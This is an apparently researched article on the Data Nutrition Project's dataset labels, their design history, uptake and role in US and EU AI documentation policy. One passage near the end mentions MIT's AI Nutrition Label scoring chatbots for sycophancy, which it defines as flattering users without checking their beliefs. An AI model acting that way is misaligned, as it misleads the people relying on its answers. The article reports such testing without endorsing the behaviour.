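# The Data Nutrition Project's influence on dataset documentation and AI policy

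## 2018 to 2023: the label and how it was meant to change practice

The Data Nutrition Project is a small American non-profit that works on the datasets used in artificial intelligence. Its founders started it in 2018 with a proposal for the Dataset Nutrition Label, a short, standard-format summary of a dataset, modelled on the Nutrition Facts panel on US food packages. By early 2023 they were on their third design of the label. The project is part of a wider movement for dataset documentation, meaning a written account, published with a dataset, of where the data came from, what it contains, and what people should and should not use it for.

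### Why document a dataset

Most AI systems learn from examples. To build software that recognises skin cancer, a developer collects photographs that doctors have already diagnosed and runs a training procedure, which adjusts a model until its answers match the diagnoses. Gaps and imbalances in the photographs tend to carry over to the model. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues that leading skin-lesion models did significantly worse on darker skin, probably because the training data included too few patients with darker skin.

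Developers often can't see such a gap because they downloaded the data from somebody else. A table in the common .csv format contains only column names and rows, with no explanation of how the data were collected or what a blank cell means. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, the paper that launched the project, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) wanted data checked before a model was built, because models often came under scrutiny only after release, when the developer had already done the work and the harm might already have happened.

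Other researchers were also working on dataset documentation. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had just proposed "Datasheets for Datasets" (2018), borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a datasheet. The dataset's creators answer a long list of questions covering composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, and maintenance, according to *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems*. Bender and Friedman were about to publish a proposal for "data statements", which are prose descriptions of the people whose language a text dataset represents. A data statement can help a developer notice that a system trained on one population is about to serve another.

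Holland and colleagues discussed both proposals and called their own "different, yet complementary". The label was to be quick to read and have a standard layout, so that a developer could compare several datasets before choosing one. Software would compute part of it directly from the data. Anyone could make a label, whereas datasheets were meant to be written by the dataset's creators.

### Four months at Assembly

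The project came out of Assembly, a programme that the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society ran for developers, managers and academics. Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort* describes a term starting on 22 January 2018, with two weeks of design and team-building, a course on the ethics of AI, and twelve weeks to build something. Twenty-one people took part, according to Berkman Klein Center's *2018 Assembly Program*. The larger Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative backed Assembly and awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022 (Knight Foundation, 2022). A grant from the initiative later supported the second label.

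Kasia Chmielinski, who co-founded and leads the project, describes how it began in Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*. The team was snacking on food left around the building while discussing "found data", the datasets people pick up online with no way to judge them. The conversation turned to food labels, and some of the team had noticed that they now paused before eating unlabelled food, so nutrition labels had changed their behaviour even when absent. The team wondered whether a label could do the same for data, and in four months they produced a prototype and the 2018 paper.

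The team also ran an anonymous online survey on how people check their data. Of the respondents, 47% said they did some form of data analysis before building a model, 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it, and 59% said they relied mainly on experience and what they had taught themselves from tutorials, blogs, papers and forums. Holland and colleagues acknowledged that the survey had a small reach and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in private companies, and they recommended a more rigorous one. They also took the answers as a sign of widespread interest in better practice, although none of the three figures measures interest. The figures give a believable picture of how informal the work was in 2018, but they are too weak to serve as a baseline for measuring later change.

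### The first label

The 2018 label was a web page built from separate modules. Only the first, Metadata, was required; a label's author could add others to suit the dataset. Holland and colleagues built seven modules and rated each for the manual effort it took and how much of the underlying data it revealed.

| Module | What it contains | Manual effort | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, share of missing cells, dates, description | High | Low |
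| Provenance | Source, author contact, version history | High | Low |
| Variables | A description of each column | High | Medium |
| Statistics | Most and least frequent entries, minimum, maximum, mean, median | Low | Medium |
| Pair Plots | Charts of any two columns against each other | Low | High |
| Probabilistic Model | Synthetic data generated from a statistical model of the dataset | Medium | High |
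| Ground Truth Correlations | Correlations with a trusted outside dataset, such as the census | Medium | High |

The demonstration used "Dollars for Docs", a database from the investigative newsroom ProPublica that lists payments drug and medical-device companies made to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. Among the simpler modules, Statistics showed at once that the drug Xarelto appeared more often than any other in a 500-row sample. Pair Plots showed that California and New York stood out for payments, though a user would need to adjust for population before comparing states.

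The Ground Truth module went further, and it shows best what the first label was for. Payment records don't include the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, but they do include zip codes, and the 2010 census has demographic figures for each of those. The module adds up the payments in every zip code, takes a demographic figure for the same places, such as the white share of residents, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two columns:

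r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the demographic figure, y is the payment total, and the bars mark averages across zip codes. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when zip codes with a higher x tend to have a higher y, and close to zero when x and y have no straight-line relationship. Holland and colleagues found that payments had a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative one with rural zip codes. Trends were similar for spending per person.

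A developer might want to train a model on these records to predict where companies will spend next. The correlation is a warning that payment amounts carry some information about race, so a model could pick up a racial pattern even if the data had no "race" column. It does not establish that companies favour white doctors, because the census figures describe the residents of a zip code, not the doctors being paid or necessarily their patients. It also does not identify a cause. Companies pay where doctors and teaching hospitals are, and those cluster for other reasons, which dividing by population does not remove. A coefficient near zero would not have ruled out a link with race either, because Pearson's measure can miss nonlinear relationships. Holland and colleagues made a similar point about the Probabilistic Model, whose output they described as a flag for the "what" that leaves the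 specialist to find the "why". They also conceded that a flawed benchmark could make the comparison useless or even harmful.

### What users changed

After 2018 the team took the prototype to data scientists, analysts, product managers and dataset owners. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), first presented at a workshop in 2020, reports three complaints. One fixed label could not suit everybody, because people use the same data in so many ways. Many data scientists wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time, the expertise or a tool. And people looking for a dataset usually have a purpose in mind, so they want to know about the problems that affect that purpose and have little patience for general information.

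The second label, from late 2020, was almost a new product. A user first saw an overview with badges showing whether anyone had done an ethical review, whether the data described people, who had paid for it and how often it changed. The user then picked a use case and a specific prediction to make, and the page showed the alerts relevant to that choice. Each alert's colour showed whether the user needed to act and whether a fix was known. According to the project's own paper, *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, red marks a problem with no known fix, such as missing data, and yellow marks one with a fix, such as a licence restriction that the user can obey. Green was for information that needed no action. In a label for New York housing data, one alert warned that some counts of existing units were estimates and explained how to find and remove them. Chmielinski compared the change to allergen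 warnings, which help the person at risk more than a list of ingredients does.

A third view contained longer written answers about the dataset's composition, provenance, collection and management. Chmielinski and colleagues took many of its questions directly from datasheets, which they credited. So from 2020 the label was in large part a way of presenting datasheet-style content, and its own contribution was how it selected and displayed that content. The team removed most of the statistics, expecting to bring them back as extra modules, but in November 2025 Li and colleagues, who include project members, still listed quantitative summaries among ongoing efforts.

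The third label dropped the step-by-step menu and put everything on one page. It showed facts about the dataset, a matrix of intended and high-risk uses, and a panel of "inference risks", the ways a model built on the data might go wrong. It also covered cleaning and curation, ethical and technical reviews, and which subpopulations the data includes. The colours now indicated risk, with green for safe, yellow for risky and grey for unknown, whereas the earlier scale had shown whether a fix existed.

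Sources date the third label differently. A preview copy of the Data Nutrition Project's website captions it "2022". Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* describes the label as already in its third generation, but lists its launch, along with a test version of an online tool called the Label Maker, as planned for early 2023. The two accounts are consistent if the label was designed in 2022 and its public release was intended for early 2023, but the record doesn't support a more definite conclusion.

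With the Label Maker, people outside the project could draft a label by answering a fixed set of questions. Li and colleagues put the number at about 60, varying with the answers; the newsletter Data x Direction, in *Data Tools*, counted 51. A person has to answer them, and two people may judge the same risk differently. To draft their label, Li and colleagues drew on published descriptions, asked the dataset's curators for more, and had two dermatologists review the draft over several rounds. This careful work was very different from the "out of the box" statistics of 2018.

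### How the label was supposed to spread

In their 2018 paper, Holland and colleagues explained how they expected the label to change the field, including people who never read one. Their theory began with convenience. Data scientists already spend time exploring a dataset before they use it. A ready-made label would shorten that stage and let them compare datasets, drop or repair a bad one, and build a better model as a result.

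The team also intended labels to get people into the habit of questioning data, including data that came without a label, just as the team had hesitated over unlabelled snacks. Publishers would then face what the paper calls an "expectation of explanation". They would start to release labels with their datasets, and they would collect data more carefully because they knew they would have to explain how they had done it.

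Finally, Holland and colleagues proposed a small mark on a dataset's web page, like the CE mark on goods sold in the European Union, to show visitors that the dataset had a label. Clicking the mark would fetch the label from a central repository, where people could also search for datasets, such as a face-recognition dataset with a particular licence and more than 100,000 samples. They also raised the idea of a consortium or governing body to consider standards, and said they would look at ways regulation could support one.

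The first step is the easiest to believe and should have been the easiest to test, but seven years later Li and colleagues called the label's direct effect on dataset choice and model performance "underexplored". The middle of the theory is circular, because users will come to expect labels only once they see them often, and publishers will write labels only once users expect them. The 2018 paper does not resolve this. Somebody has to produce many labels before either habit exists, each taking an hour or a week of expert time, and it is not obvious who would pay for that work.

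The designers conceded other weaknesses, including the label's handling of closed data. In 2018 they hoped a label might let outsiders check a dataset that its owner would not release. But by their own ratings, the modules best suited to exposing bias also exposed most of the data. They accepted that the owner would probably have to write such a label, so outsiders would have to trust the party they were checking. The team used open datasets for the second label because it needed access to the data.

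A label can also become outdated if its dataset keeps changing. Chmielinski and colleagues added a date field and argued that much of the label would remain accurate as long as the dataset's columns and uses stayed the same. That argument is reasonable for a licence, but less so for a claim about who is in the data.

They also named the risk that someone would use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known problems. They considered this impossible with the 2020 label, probably because the project's staff were then building labels together with the dataset owners, but possible with later versions. The Label Maker loosened that control, though in the case Li and colleagues describe, the project's team still approved the finished label before it went public. That is a reasonable safeguard for a few dozen labels, but it would slow publication if there were thousands.

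### A food label without a food law

Holland and colleagues used the food panel as evidence as well as a metaphor. They cited surveys in which more than 80% of American consumers said they looked at the panel when choosing food, and about a third said, five years after the mandate, that they had stopped buying a product because of what they read there. These figures are self-reported. The paper also acknowledges that the research deals mainly with consumers and much less with how the food industry responded. The data label's theory most needs support on how dataset publishers, the counterpart to food companies, would respond.

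The larger difficulty is that shoppers learned to expect the nutrition panel because the law had put it on packages. Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act in 1990, and the first mandatory labels appeared in 1994, according to *Podcast Topic*, a page from the Duke University podcast The Leading Voices in Food. Holland and colleagues reversed that order, putting expectation first and regulation, perhaps, at the end. The same page blames politics and industry lobbying for keeping simpler front-of-package labels out of the United States, which is a bad sign for any label that depends on the goodwill of those who have to print it.

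Two more differences weaken the analogy. A nutrition panel compares measured amounts with daily reference values, whereas the later data labels rest largely on written judgements, and there is no reference value for a "healthy" dataset. Shoppers also have a stronger personal reason to read the label than developers do, because shoppers eat the food, while developers may never meet the people their model fails.

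A closer precedent is the "Privacy Nutrition Label" that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft had designed for website privacy policies. No law required it. In user tests, people found information faster and more accurately with the label than with the alternatives, and enjoyed the reading more. Holland, Hosny and colleagues describe labels of this kind as voluntary in a revised text of *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, so they understood the difference from food labels. The user tests are good evidence that a well-designed summary helps its readers, but because participants were shown the label, the tests don't indicate whether companies would publish one without being asked.

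## 2020 to 2026: who used the label, and who built something like it

Before any law required labels, the people who made them were mostly the project's staff and partners. Their work counts as direct use, which means labeling a dataset with the project's method or tool. The label itself is the proof, preferably linked from the page where people download the data, since few of them will look for it elsewhere.

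Influence counts as acknowledged only if a work, product or rule cites the Data Nutrition Project or names it as a source. If a product looks like the project's label but no source credits the project, no one can claim more than a resemblance. This is weak evidence of influence, because a designer who wants to fit a complicated subject on one panel can copy the nutrition label on a cereal box without having heard of the project.

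### The labelled datasets

Chmielinski and colleagues reported that the team was working on three labels in 2020. One covered state-level US figures from The Atlantic's COVID Tracking Project. Another, developed with JustFix, a non-profit that builds tools for tenants, covered eviction and housing-complaint records for New York City. The third, developed with the imaging informatics group at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, covered melanoma photographs that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) had released in 2018 and 2020. The team promised to put all three labels on its website, and it says on a preview copy of the site that it published a set of prototypes in late 2020. The COVID label is the best documented because their paper reproduces all three of its screens.

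These labels show that dataset owners would cooperate when the project supplied the staff and the method, but not whether an owner would have started a label alone.

The skin-image work lasted longest. The Data Nutrition Project lists as a collaborator Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist who directs the Sloan Kettering imaging group and leads the AI working group of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The label that Li and colleagues described in 2025 also concerns skin images. In ISIC's *Official dataset of the SIIM-ISIC Melanoma Classification Challenge* (2020), laboratory examination of tissue confirmed every malignant diagnosis, but a benign one could rest on expert agreement or on follow-up over time. A model trained on these images therefore learns to recognize benign lesions partly from doctors' opinions. The images came from six institutions in Spain, Austria, Greece,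 Australia and the United States, and a developer building a tool for darker skin would have good reason to ask who the patients were. Sloan Kettering, one of the six, also took part in making the label, which allowed unusually good access to the facts but made the label less of an outside check.

According to HKS Spotlight's *Dataset Nutrition Label*, an undated case study, the project also worked with a consortium of hospitals to make labels for datasets on melanoma and rare diseases. The project was then preparing 10 to 20 more labels for Harvard datasets that academics and companies often use as benchmarks. Consumer Reports displayed a third-generation label for the TaxBills NYC dataset. It is unclear whether that label came from the work with JustFix.

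The named datasets with labels number about half a dozen, counting the two years of ISIC images separately and including the dataset from the 2025 dermatology paper. The hospital labels and any Harvard labels that the team finished would raise the number. The total is probably still small, because the plans for producing labels in quantity kept changing. For 2021, Chmielinski and colleagues planned more labels, a form for writing them faster and a screen for comparing datasets. Around the start of 2023, the project was still planning a "Labels Library" for the datasets most often used to train AI.

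### A partner that published a datasheet

The project's website also lists a collaboration with Microsoft Research on a sign-language dataset. Microsoft Research's *ASL Citizen*, released publicly in June 2023, contains about 84,000 videos of 2,700 signs in American Sign Language. The project's page is the only evidence of the collaboration, and it doesn't show that the work produced a label. Microsoft's main page for the dataset doesn't mention a nutrition label. For more detail, Microsoft Research refers readers to a datasheet in the format of Gebru and colleagues.

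The datasheet is thorough and includes the sort of warning that would appear at the top of a label. The team recruited signers largely through its own Deaf community networks, and women are over-represented in the videos. Microsoft Research asks people not to use the data for technology presented as a replacement for interpreters. It also warns that recognising single signs is a very different task from translating signed sentences, where signs change depending on the signs around them and the grammar differs.

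A reader has to find those warnings among dozens of answers, two of which are hard to reconcile. In one, the researchers say that each video has a user ID linked to a file of demographic information, such as the signer's gender, which they provide because it could help people study fairness. In a later answer, they say that the dataset does not identify subpopulations and that they do not release individual demographics. The 2020 label had a yes-or-no badge for this, "Information about Subpopulations", so whoever filled it in would have had to choose between the two answers. That is a decent argument for adding a short label to a datasheet, though Microsoft's own pages for this dataset offered only the datasheet.

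### Paying for labels

The grant for the second label came through the Miami Foundation and ran from July 2019 to December 2020. On an earlier preview copy of its website, the Data Nutrition Project offered only workshops, including one that has participants "be the algorithm" and then discuss how bias gets in. A later copy adds consulting and a "Label-as-a-Service", in which the project builds a certified label for a company's private dataset.

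The paid service partly solves the problem of closed data, since an outsider would see the data before vouching for them. But the company under review also pays the reviewer, so the project's process for checking its labels matters a lot. On both copies of the site, the project says it is still refining that process.

In 2022 the project won the Digital Humanity Award at Prix Ars Electronica, an international prize for art and science, for the second label. Its two listed awards from 2023 were both for work on auditing. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund backed an independent audit framework for medical AI, which the project was to develop with Rotemberg, and the Mozilla Foundation paid for a closed meeting of experts on AI auditing. This suggests that funders found the project's expertise easier to support than labels, its main product.

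The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, listed the project as active in an entry last changed in April 2025, and project members co-wrote the November 2025 dermatology paper. It is unclear how much the project did in 2026.

### A quality score for humanitarian data

The best-documented request from an outside organisation came from a dataset host, the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), a United Nations site where aid organisations share data about crises. HDX opened in July 2014 with 800 datasets and held about 20,000 as its tenth anniversary approached, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Roadmap for the Evolution of HDX*. The Centre manages the site, and its staff check every upload by hand, as described in HDX's *Responsible Data Sharing on HDX*.

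The HDX team wanted to prioritize the quality of its data over quantity, and it asked the Data Nutrition Project to research and prototype quality measures. The project's report is dated April 2023, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data released it that September. The project's own summary, *Quality Measures for Humanitarian Data*, is on the Centre's website.

The researchers began by reading about a dozen reports on data quality in the humanitarian sector and comparing them with a 2015 UN quality framework. HDX already had its own criteria, including relevance, accuracy and timeliness, but the researchers found that an account of credibility was missing. HDX accepts data only from organisations it has approved, and people who trust an organisation can easily trust its data without checking it separately.

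They then prototyped a score on two datasets chosen in advance. The score measures how much information about a dataset is available but does not grade its content. Suppose two agencies upload surveys of displaced families. One notes that its interviewers reached only the largest camp, and the other notes that its interviewers reached every district. Both surveys earn the same credit because both include a note on coverage. A survey with no note earns no credit, even if its coverage was perfect.

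The prototype score suits a site that depends on other people's data, because an agency loses no points for admitting to a gap. The project was concerned that quality measures could discourage organisations from being open about their data, or from sharing them at all. But a bad dataset with complete documentation would get full marks, and an aid worker in a hurry could mistake a high score for a recommendation. The project acknowledged that a single score across different kinds of dataset might be useless or look arbitrary, and one of its mock-ups replaced it with several summary tags.

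The project said the main tension was between usefulness and scale, and called it the most common challenge in work on dataset transparency. Software can check 20,000 datasets for empty fields overnight, but it can't easily tell that a list of villages is wrong because half the residents fled last week. Somebody who knows the area can, but humanitarian organisations have few such people, and having them review every upload would delay data that aid workers need quickly. Consistency was also a problem, because the measures have to change as crises do, while users want to compare this year's data with last year's.

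The project concluded that HDX should define quality but leave most of the assessment to others, because HDX lacked the specialist knowledge to judge every dataset from every region. HDX could decide what information it wanted, collect it from the organisations that supplied the data, and display it clearly. The project suggested starting with information that HDX already held but showed in different parts of the site, such as whether anyone had checked a dataset for the risk of identifying people. Outside experts could contribute their own assessments. HDX could also make some fields compulsory, perhaps including one for intended use, to help users compare similar datasets and choose between them.

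All this was much plainer than the project's own label. In 2018 its founders had imagined a central repository of labels for every kind of dataset. Five years later, advising a host with thousands of datasets, they recommended better use of existing metadata, some automation and help from specialists. The advice was sensible, and by giving it they in effect admitted that handmade labels would not work at that scale.

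### What the exchange did next

Beyond this study, the host's priorities for 2023 included exploring "data quality grades or scores" for some of the datasets in its Data Grids, the United Nations reported. The Grids, which predate the study, are tables of the most important data for each crisis. Under the criteria in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Services*, a dataset counts if it is timely, in a common format and detailed enough to show areas within a country.

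*The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2025* (2025), from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, estimates that 74% of the crisis data across 22 humanitarian operations was available and up to date at the start of 2025. Another 17% was available but out of date. These figures measure something different from the prototype score, although both involve counting what is available. The Grids record whether a country has, say, a recent dataset on food prices, so a country could do well on them even if its datasets came with no explanation. The prototype recorded whether a dataset came with enough information for a user to judge it.

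A later addition to HDX is closer to the project's advice. HeiGIT, a German institute for geographic information technology, produces quality reports on the site's OpenStreetMap data, which volunteers compile. The reports cover roads and buildings and are updated about every three months. An outside specialist assesses the data and the host displays the result, as the project had recommended. But HeiGIT's *Introducing ohsome quality API country reports for OpenStreetMap data quality* traces the idea to the institute's own work with the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team in 2024. That account suggests that the reports resemble the project's advice but were not influenced by it. It is unclear whether HDX ever used the prototype score.

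The study counts as acknowledged influence rather than direct use. HDX asked for the project's help, and the Centre published the findings under the project's name. But the work produced a prototype score and design proposals, and no dataset received a label.

### Credit, citations and company schemes

Citations are the usual evidence of influence in research, but some matter much more than others. Chmielinski and colleagues' 2020 paper cites "Datasheets for Datasets" and reuses many of its questions in the label, but it cites Google's Model Cards and IBM's FactSheets only as related work. A citation count would treat all three alike. Papers that cite the label differ in the same way, so a citation counts here as more than a mention only if the paper uses the label or builds on it.

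The project claims more on its website, where it says "this area of work" has inspired four schemes at large platforms and research initiatives.

| Scheme | What it documents | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Model Cards | Trained models | 2019 |
| IBM's FactSheets | AI services | 2019 |
| Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML | The stages of building a machine-learning system | 2019 |
| Apple's privacy labels | Personal data that apps collect | 2020 |

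Earlier in the same sentence, the project names datasheets, data statements and a "nutrition label" for rankings, which other researchers had published in 2018. "This area of work" therefore covers the whole movement, and the claim is easier to defend for the movement than for the project.

All four schemes came after the label's first paper in May 2018, so the label could have influenced them, but most have more direct possible sources. Timnit Gebru, who led the datasheets proposal, also co-wrote the Model Cards paper, so she could have brought the idea of documenting datasets directly to Google's scheme. Deborah Raji worked on both Model Cards and ABOUT ML. The title of IBM's paper points to a different model, the "supplier's declarations of conformity" in which manufacturers declare that their products meet a standard. The label may still have contributed, since researchers in a small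 field read one another's papers, but the order of events can't establish that it did.

Apple's labels have the weakest connection to the project. They tell people what an app does with their personal information, and the older privacy label from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft covers the same subject. Apple is much more likely to have drawn on that label than on one for training data, and some other designers may also have taken the nutrition metaphor from it.

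Bandy's *Data Card Nutrition Label Template* is harder to classify. It lists a dataset's details under the heading "Dataset Facts", in the style of a food panel, but its description on Overleaf, a site for writing scientific documents, refers readers to the datasheet method of Gebru and colleagues for complete documentation. Bandy made the template for a datasheet about BookCorpus, a collection of books that developers have used to train language models. The template shows how the two formats can work together, with a short panel for a first look and a longer document for the details.

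By 2026 the nutrition label metaphor had spread to finished AI products. MIT's *AI Nutrition Label* rates chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on qualities such as factual accuracy, harmful bias and sycophancy (reinforcing a user's beliefs without checking them). A simulated user with a set persona talks to the chatbot, and an automated judge scores the whole conversation against criteria from experts. Researchers review samples to check the judge's reliability. The scores summarise performance in these tests and do not predict how a chatbot will respond to any particular person.

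The MIT label comes from the Media Lab, which had helped to run the programme where the Data Nutrition Project began. That connection alone does not mean the label credits the project, and it covers chatbot behaviour rather than datasets. The MIT label is in some ways closer to a food panel, because it shows measured scores to the people who will use the product. A reader could learn from it that a chatbot tends to flatter its users, but finding out whether the training data were responsible would require information that the developer may never have published.

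## 2022 to 2026: from voluntary labels to legal duties

By 2022, regulators in the United States and Europe were considering how much developers should have to disclose about their data, and the Data Nutrition Project contributed to both discussions.

### A comment and a workshop

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had asked for views on possible rules for "commercial surveillance", meaning the collection and use of data about consumers. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic submitted a comment on 21 October 2022 for the Berkman Klein Center and its projects, including the Data Nutrition Project, as Fjeld reports in *Comment to the FTC on Transparency and Commercial Surveillance* (2022). Three law students drafted it with the clinic's staff, and the contributors included Kasia Chmielinski and Sarah Newman of the Data Nutrition Project. Olivia Klein, writing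 for Harvard Law School, says the students spoke to each project's leaders, looked for common themes and took the ideas back to them.

The clinic recommended disclosure requirements that were specific but flexible enough for companies that handle data differently. It also wanted companies to collect data only from people who had opted in, and to involve teenagers in designing the services they use. Its long-term goal was "end-to-end data transparency", which would let people ask a company what it knew about them, see where their data had gone and have it deleted. The clinic accepted that companies could not rebuild their systems for this soon.

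Little of this resembles the label. The comment was about consumers' personal data, and in Fjeld's summary the clinic warns against one-size-fits-all rules, whereas the label depends on a standard format. Fjeld notes that the recommendations align with a bill from Representative Suzan DelBene, but she introduced it in March 2021, well before the comment. The FTC issued no proposed rule before Lina Khan, the chair who had opened the process, left in January 2025, so until then the comment had no draft rule to influence.

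The European workshop was more directly connected to datasets. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act follows the pattern of EU product law, in which legislators set general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. A company that follows the official standard is presumed to comply. A documentation format included in such a standard could therefore spread quickly without appearing in the Act.

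The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, met the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC online on 8 and 9 June 2022 to discuss what standards AI data would need. The agenda, *Putting Science into Standards* (CEN and CENELEC 2022), lists Chmielinski as a speaker for the "Dataset Nutrition label" in a session on creating and documenting datasets. The other three panellists came from a German research institute, a German engineering association and a French industrial consortium.

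In *Data Quality Requirements for Inclusive, Non-Biased and Trustworthy AI*, the organisers, Balahur, Jenet and colleagues (2022), name the label alongside datasheets as a well-structured approach that was "starting to have a wide adoption". This was generous, since only a handful of labels had been published. They also list the project among toolkits that generate documentation automatically, and say most such toolkits can find duplicates, outliers and mislabelled entries. This description fits the 2018 prototype much better than the 2022 label, which consisted mostly of written text.

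The panel settled on four priorities. Two of them, a standard checklist for dataset quality and a method for tracing where data came from, looked fairly easy because people could build on existing work. The other two, a shared vocabulary and standard documentation software, would take far more effort because experts disagreed and data varied so much between fields. The panellists said that companies had little incentive to document data and tended to see transparency as against their interests. Balahur and colleagues thought existing formats, including the label, could be a good basis for future standards, but they did not recommend adopting any particular format.

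### The Joint Research Centre's review

Two of the people who wrote the workshop report then helped to compare the formats more systematically in *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (Micheli, Hupont and colleagues, 2023). The study began with six influential proposals, including the label, and gathered 2,237 papers that cited them or that they cited. Several rounds of screening left 36 distinct approaches. The researchers chose the original six partly for their citations and their adoption by practitioners, so the label's inclusion is decent evidence of its standing with researchers.

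In their review, Micheli and colleagues sorted each approach by what it documents, how it does so, whom it is for and what concerns it addresses. They did not score or rank the label against EU rules. They classified it as a set of "widgets", or modular elements, that document data of any kind with some automation. They listed AI developers as its only main audience, and quality and ethics as its main concerns. For datasheets, they listed seven audiences, including auditors and regulators.

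That result is awkward for anyone hoping to use the label to comply with the AI Act, which requires documentation that authorities can inspect. Twelve of the 36 approaches were aimed at regulators and 15 at auditors, and the label was in neither group. Micheli and colleagues thought widgets could supply some of the information authorities need, but they considered short, visual formats more suitable for helping people find and compare datasets. They found few approaches that concentrated on this, although the EU wants it too because its data strategy depends on companies and public bodies sharing data. On their evidence, the label suited the EU's data-sharing policies better than its rules on risky AI.

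### The CLeAR framework

The project gave its most direct advice to policymakers two years after the workshop. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) set out principles for documenting datasets, models and whole AI systems. Five of the 13 authors belonged to the project. The others included Michael Hind of IBM, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Mary Gray of Microsoft Research, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Hind had worked on IBM's FactSheets and Mitchell on Model Cards, so people behind competing formats now agreed on what good documentation should achieve.

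CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Comparable documentation has a consistent format, so readers can compare datasets. Legible documentation makes sense to its intended audience, and actionable documentation gives that audience enough detail to make a decision. Documentation is robust if someone keeps it up to date.

These aims conflict, most visibly comparing and customising. Suppose a developer is choosing between two collections of recorded speech. If both have the same fixed form, the developer can compare them line by line, but a form meant for every kind of data may have no question about dialect, which matters most for speech. IBM's FactSheets let each owner write questions to suit the data, but one owner might then list the dialects in every clip while the other lists only the speakers' ages, so the developer can't compare the collections on either point.

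Chmielinski and colleagues suggest a compromise in which every dataset's documentation covers a common core, including source, licence and intended use, and adds questions specific to the dataset's field. They concede that some of the label's standard questions are not relevant to every dataset. They also describe labels as handmade, which is hard to reconcile with the European descriptions of the label as automated.

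In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, a talk for the Open Source Initiative, Chmielinski later judged the label by the same principles. The label did well on guidance about use, but it is not attached to the dataset, so someone could download the data without seeing it. A Hugging Face dataset card appears with the data, but the example in the talk lacked guidance on use.

The framework's boldest claim is that documentation should be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system. This put regulation ahead of habit, which the founders had relied on in 2018. But Chmielinski and colleagues called documentation "necessary but not sufficient for accountability". A document showing that a hospital's diagnostic system works badly for some patients does not make them safer unless somebody has the duty to read it and the power to restrict the system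 or switch it off.

They argue well that documentation is useful, but offer little evidence that making it compulsory produces good documentation. They would also let owners redact trade secrets, and leave regulators to decide what a company may withhold, which is the hardest part of writing such a law.

Chmielinski and colleagues cite a May 2023 Senate hearing, led by Richard Blumenthal, as a sign of political interest because it included several calls for "fact sheets" or "nutrition labels" for AI. These terms can't be traced to the project by wording alone, since IBM already had FactSheets and the food metaphor was common. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, gives "data set nutrition labels" as another name for datasheets. The phrase had clearly reached the government, but without the distinction between labels and datasheets that the label's designers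 had drawn in 2018.

### A draft American standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been preparing a voluntary standard for documenting datasets and models. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) has a dataset template with six headings: identification, intended use, usage rights, composition and provenance, evaluation, and maintenance. The intended use section would also describe what the dataset is not meant for, and the evaluation section could include an analysis of risks.

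This is close to what the label covers, and the discussion of trade-offs is close to CLeAR's. For instance, NIST warns that more thorough documentation is harder to read and keep current. But the outline's main text mentions neither the label nor CLeAR, and NIST drew on a large literature in which these ideas are common, so the similarity does not show that either one influenced the outline.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) expanded the outline into a full public draft in July 2026. Organisations need not claim to follow it, but any that do would have to meet the template's requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz report that companies in particular had told NIST a common standard would save time and expertise. NIST plans to send the final version through a US committee to SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI standards. Balahur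 and colleagues describe SC 42 as the main source of international AI standards, which European bodies can adopt, so an American template could eventually help companies comply with EU law.

The draft does not cover complete AI systems, an area NIST considers too immature to standardise. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected to the same exclusion in the 2025 outline because many serious risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. For example, a dataset of job applications and the model trained on it might both be well documented, but the hiring software that combines them could still reject people for reasons neither document mentions.

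### What the EU requires

The AI Act contains two sets of documentation duties with different audiences. One applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to diagnose patients. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to consider where their training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned the data, what biases the data might contain and what is missing. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date.

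Annex IV lists what goes into that documentation, including the data's provenance, main characteristics, selection, labelling and cleaning. A completed label or datasheet would cover many of these points. However, the provider prepares the file for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so a developer looking for a dataset would not normally see it.

As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

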